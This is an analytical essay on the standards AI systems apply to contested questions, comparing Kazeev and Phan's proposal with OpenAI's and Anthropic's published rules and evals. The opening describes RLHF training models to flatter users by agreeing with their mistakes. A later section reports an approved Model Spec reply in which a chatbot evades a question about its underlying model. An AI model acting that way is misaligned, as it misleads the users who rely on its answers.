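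RLHF can amplify raters' mild preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the model. If 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees with a mistaken user to one that corrects the mistake, the model could learn to agree almost every time.

Developers already treat flattery as a defect, even though raters reward it. On 29 October, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-6 in ChatGPT would reduce overly flattering language for free users and some others (reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). In August, the company had also clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Kazeev and Phan infer that the field has accepted their principle in practice, since it deliberately keeps some human preferences out of its models.

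People's responses to flattery show that immediate reactions are a poor guide, but not that all preferences are. Wanting an accurate assistant is also a preference, so developers could ask people what they want on reflection. For example, they could ask what someone would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan consider this only a partial remedy, because people's existing beliefs can still distort their answers. The appeal of flattery also varies by topic. Stray and colleagues found that, on divisive political issues, people approved of balanced replies almost as much as replies that argued only for their own side.

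### Culture, unjust laws and democracy

Critics object that accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness come from one tradition, the post-Enlightenment West. Kazeev and Phan grant that nobody can defend a minimum standard from outside every tradition. They answer that popularity doesn't determine whether a reply meets their standards, and that almost any aim is easier to achieve with accurate information and predictable rules.

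That answer is convincing for accuracy, since farmers in any culture need correct weather forecasts. It is less convincing for lawfulness, because a bribe can help the person who pays it even if bribery makes everyone else worse off. Being externally checkable also doesn't make a standard worth adopting. Anyone can check whether advice conforms to a particular scripture, but people who don't follow that scripture wouldn't accept it as a minimum standard.

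A more serious problem is that the floor excludes less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They want it to stop AI systems from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence, but someone can favour these without stating a falsehood. For example, evidence of harm refutes the claim that hitting children is good for them, but not the claim that they deserve it. The law may also allow these practices. Parents can lawfully use corporal punishment at home in over 130 jurisdictions.

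Kazeev and Phan count a view as a legitimate trade-off if it respects the floor and no external benchmark settles the question. They also say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark. To exclude prejudice that is honest, lawful and free of factual error, they would need a further standard, such as basic rights, and a moral argument for it.

Unjust laws create another difficulty. Kazeev and Phan value the rule of law, meaning predictable rules that bind citizens and the state, but they don't claim that every statute is just. They distinguish laws that require silence from laws that require falsehood. For example, European law gives people a right to have some search results about them removed. A company can comply as narrowly as the law permits and disclose that it has left something out. A model can also decline to discuss a subject if a government forbids the truth about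 it. But if a government orders models to endorse a false claim, no reply meets the standard, and the company must obey or leave the market.

The harder case is an unjust law that a state applies predictably to everyone. Consensual sex between people of the same sex is a crime in 67 countries, and a user in one of them might ask how to keep a relationship secret from the police. Kazeev and Phan say that AI systems shouldn't help people evade *legitimate* adjudication, so the answer depends on whether the law is legitimate. Predictability can't show that, and deciding it again requires a moral judgement that the floor doesn't provide.

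Lawfulness can also disadvantage people who live under bad institutions. In a 2019 survey, 54% of citizens in Lebanon said they had used personal connections to get public services. Kazeev and Phan accept that this is a rational response and not a defect of character, but they argue that an AI system that helped people use connections would strengthen the institutions that made connections necessary. That may be true for society as a whole, but a user who got no help would fall behind everyone who used connections anyway.

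The democratic objection is that people should decide for themselves which standards govern a powerful technology. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often endorsed exclusion, and that a fair process can produce a bad norm. They also deny that preference training is democratic, since it follows whichever raters a company pays. This last point is a strong argument against treating RLHF as democratic, but it doesn't apply to a referendum or a citizens' assembly.

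A company could also write an excellent floor and still have no right to impose it, which is the problem of legitimacy that Gabriel raised. Democracies often deal with this by adopting constitutions that limit later majorities. A public body could do the same for AI. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. They are more wary of letting all parties negotiate its content, because people who reject honesty or the rule of law would then help write it.

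### One answer that everyone can check

A single standard also helps an AI system treat people more consistently. Two applicants with identical circumstances should get the same answer about whether they qualify for housing benefit. If officials disagree about the rule, a system that sampled from their opinions would tell some applicants that they qualify and others that they don't, based on chance rather than a reason they could challenge.

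Consistency also makes broken promises easier to detect. If a company promises that its system will never recommend hitting a child, a single reply that does so proves a breach. But an auditor would need many replies to check a promise that a view held by 10% of people will appear in 10% of replies. It would take about 240 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that the true rate was only 5%.

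These are good reasons not to sample answers at random, but they don't require the system to take a side. An Overton reply can be the same for everyone, and an auditor can check whether it includes each view. However, when every user gets the same answer, a mistake reaches all of them, so consistency is most valuable where people can notice an error and appeal.

Accountability depends on a public standard too. When Anthropic announced its constitution for Claude, it argued that publishing the document lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours Anthropic intended. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, agrees with Anthropic that it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but objects that it doesn't specify who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. Users can therefore hold Anthropic to the current text without knowing who must agree to change it.

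### Who decides what is settled

Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, popular support can make a view reasonable, except on questions with a verifiable answer. Without that exception, every reply about the origin of species would have to include creationism, since a 2019 Gallup poll cited by Kazeev and Phan found that 40% of Americans believe in it.

Such false balance can mislead readers even if every sentence in a reply is true, because giving each side a paragraph suggests that experts are evenly divided. Kazeev and Phan add that repetition can make a falsehood feel truer, which matters for a system that answers millions of people.

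Developers can also make the opposite mistake and treat an open question as settled. That would suppress opinions that may be true, as Mill feared, in every conversation at once. Developers can reduce both risks by separating facts from values within a question. Whether schools should require vaccination depends partly on how safe vaccines are, and an AI system should state the safety evidence plainly. It also depends on how far the state may limit parents' choices, and on that question the system should describe several views.

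The separation is never complete, because someone must choose which facts to mention. A reply about a tax rise could begin with the services the tax would fund or the investment it might discourage. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* made this objection to OpenAI's rules, arguing that it was naive or disingenuous to imply that "important context" could be free of controversy.

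### The companies' rules on contested questions

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, divides contested questions by type (OpenAI, 2025). The table gives examples from it.

| Request | Intended reply |
|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | The position with the strongest scientific support |
| Should euthanasia be legal? | Laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, without a stance |
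| Should slavery be legal? | A clear statement that slavery is wrong |
| Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | Yes, with no show of neutrality |
| Write an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys | The argument, without objections |

This amounts to Overton pluralism by default and steerable pluralism on request, within limits set by facts and fundamental rights. The limit set by rights covers what Kazeev and Phan's floor leaves out, and OpenAI could add it only by taking a moral position. Under the rules, refusing to discuss a polarising topic also counted as pursuing an agenda, because silence favours the status quo.

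Models were told to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but not told which of the two should prevail when they conflict. Creationism in the United States, for example, has 40% acceptance and almost no evidential support. The separate rule on factual questions would settle this example, but not a dispute where the evidence favors one side without being conclusive.

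OpenAI's rules on honesty were looser than the minimum standard Kazeev and Phan propose. By default, models were not to lie, but an explicit instruction could override this. In one example, a developer builds a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to hide that fact. When a user asks about it, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. Kazeev and Phan would rule out this reply whatever the developer wanted. OpenAI did warn that using its models to mislead people might break its usage policies.

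OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec more than once, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a text organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Kazeev and Phan would ask which norms the AI should follow, since bribery is normal in some places.

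Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier version and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns against optimising for immediate approval and against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". These resemble flattery and paternalism, the two kinds of deception that Kazeev and Phan describe. OpenAI wants the model to point out what a user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases, a fault shared by the older example about tall people.

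Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. Under the constitution, Claude should present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, so it often has to judge whether a consensus exists. That approach can handle questions nobody foresaw, but outsiders can check a list of rules more easily than a judgement.

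According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic has also given Claude more specific instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be able to pass the *Ideological Turing Test*, which means describing an opposing view as well as its supporters would.

Anthropic warns in the constitution that Claude's behaviour might not always match its ideals, so the rules alone don't show what users get. In November 2025, the company published a test of political even-handedness that compared replies to paired prompts from opposing sides. According to Fortune, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The small differences near the top may depend on which AI model grades the replies. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that two AI graders seemed to apply the same instructions differently. Claude marked a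 pair as uneven if both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive, and gave such differences more weight than the other grader did.

In March 2026, OpenAI published a broader test, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Its 596 prompts, written with help from AI models, cover 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if its median grade over five attempts was 6 or 7. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the rise since GPT-4o reflects changes OpenAI made to the Spec after training the older models.

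Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because most of the prompts are simple and they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how common such requests are. The test has fewer than three prompts for each part of the Spec, so the overall scores also provide little evidence of how models handle abortion or euthanasia. Because the test measures compliance with OpenAI's rules, a model could score 100% even if one of those rules gave a popular falsehood too much attention.
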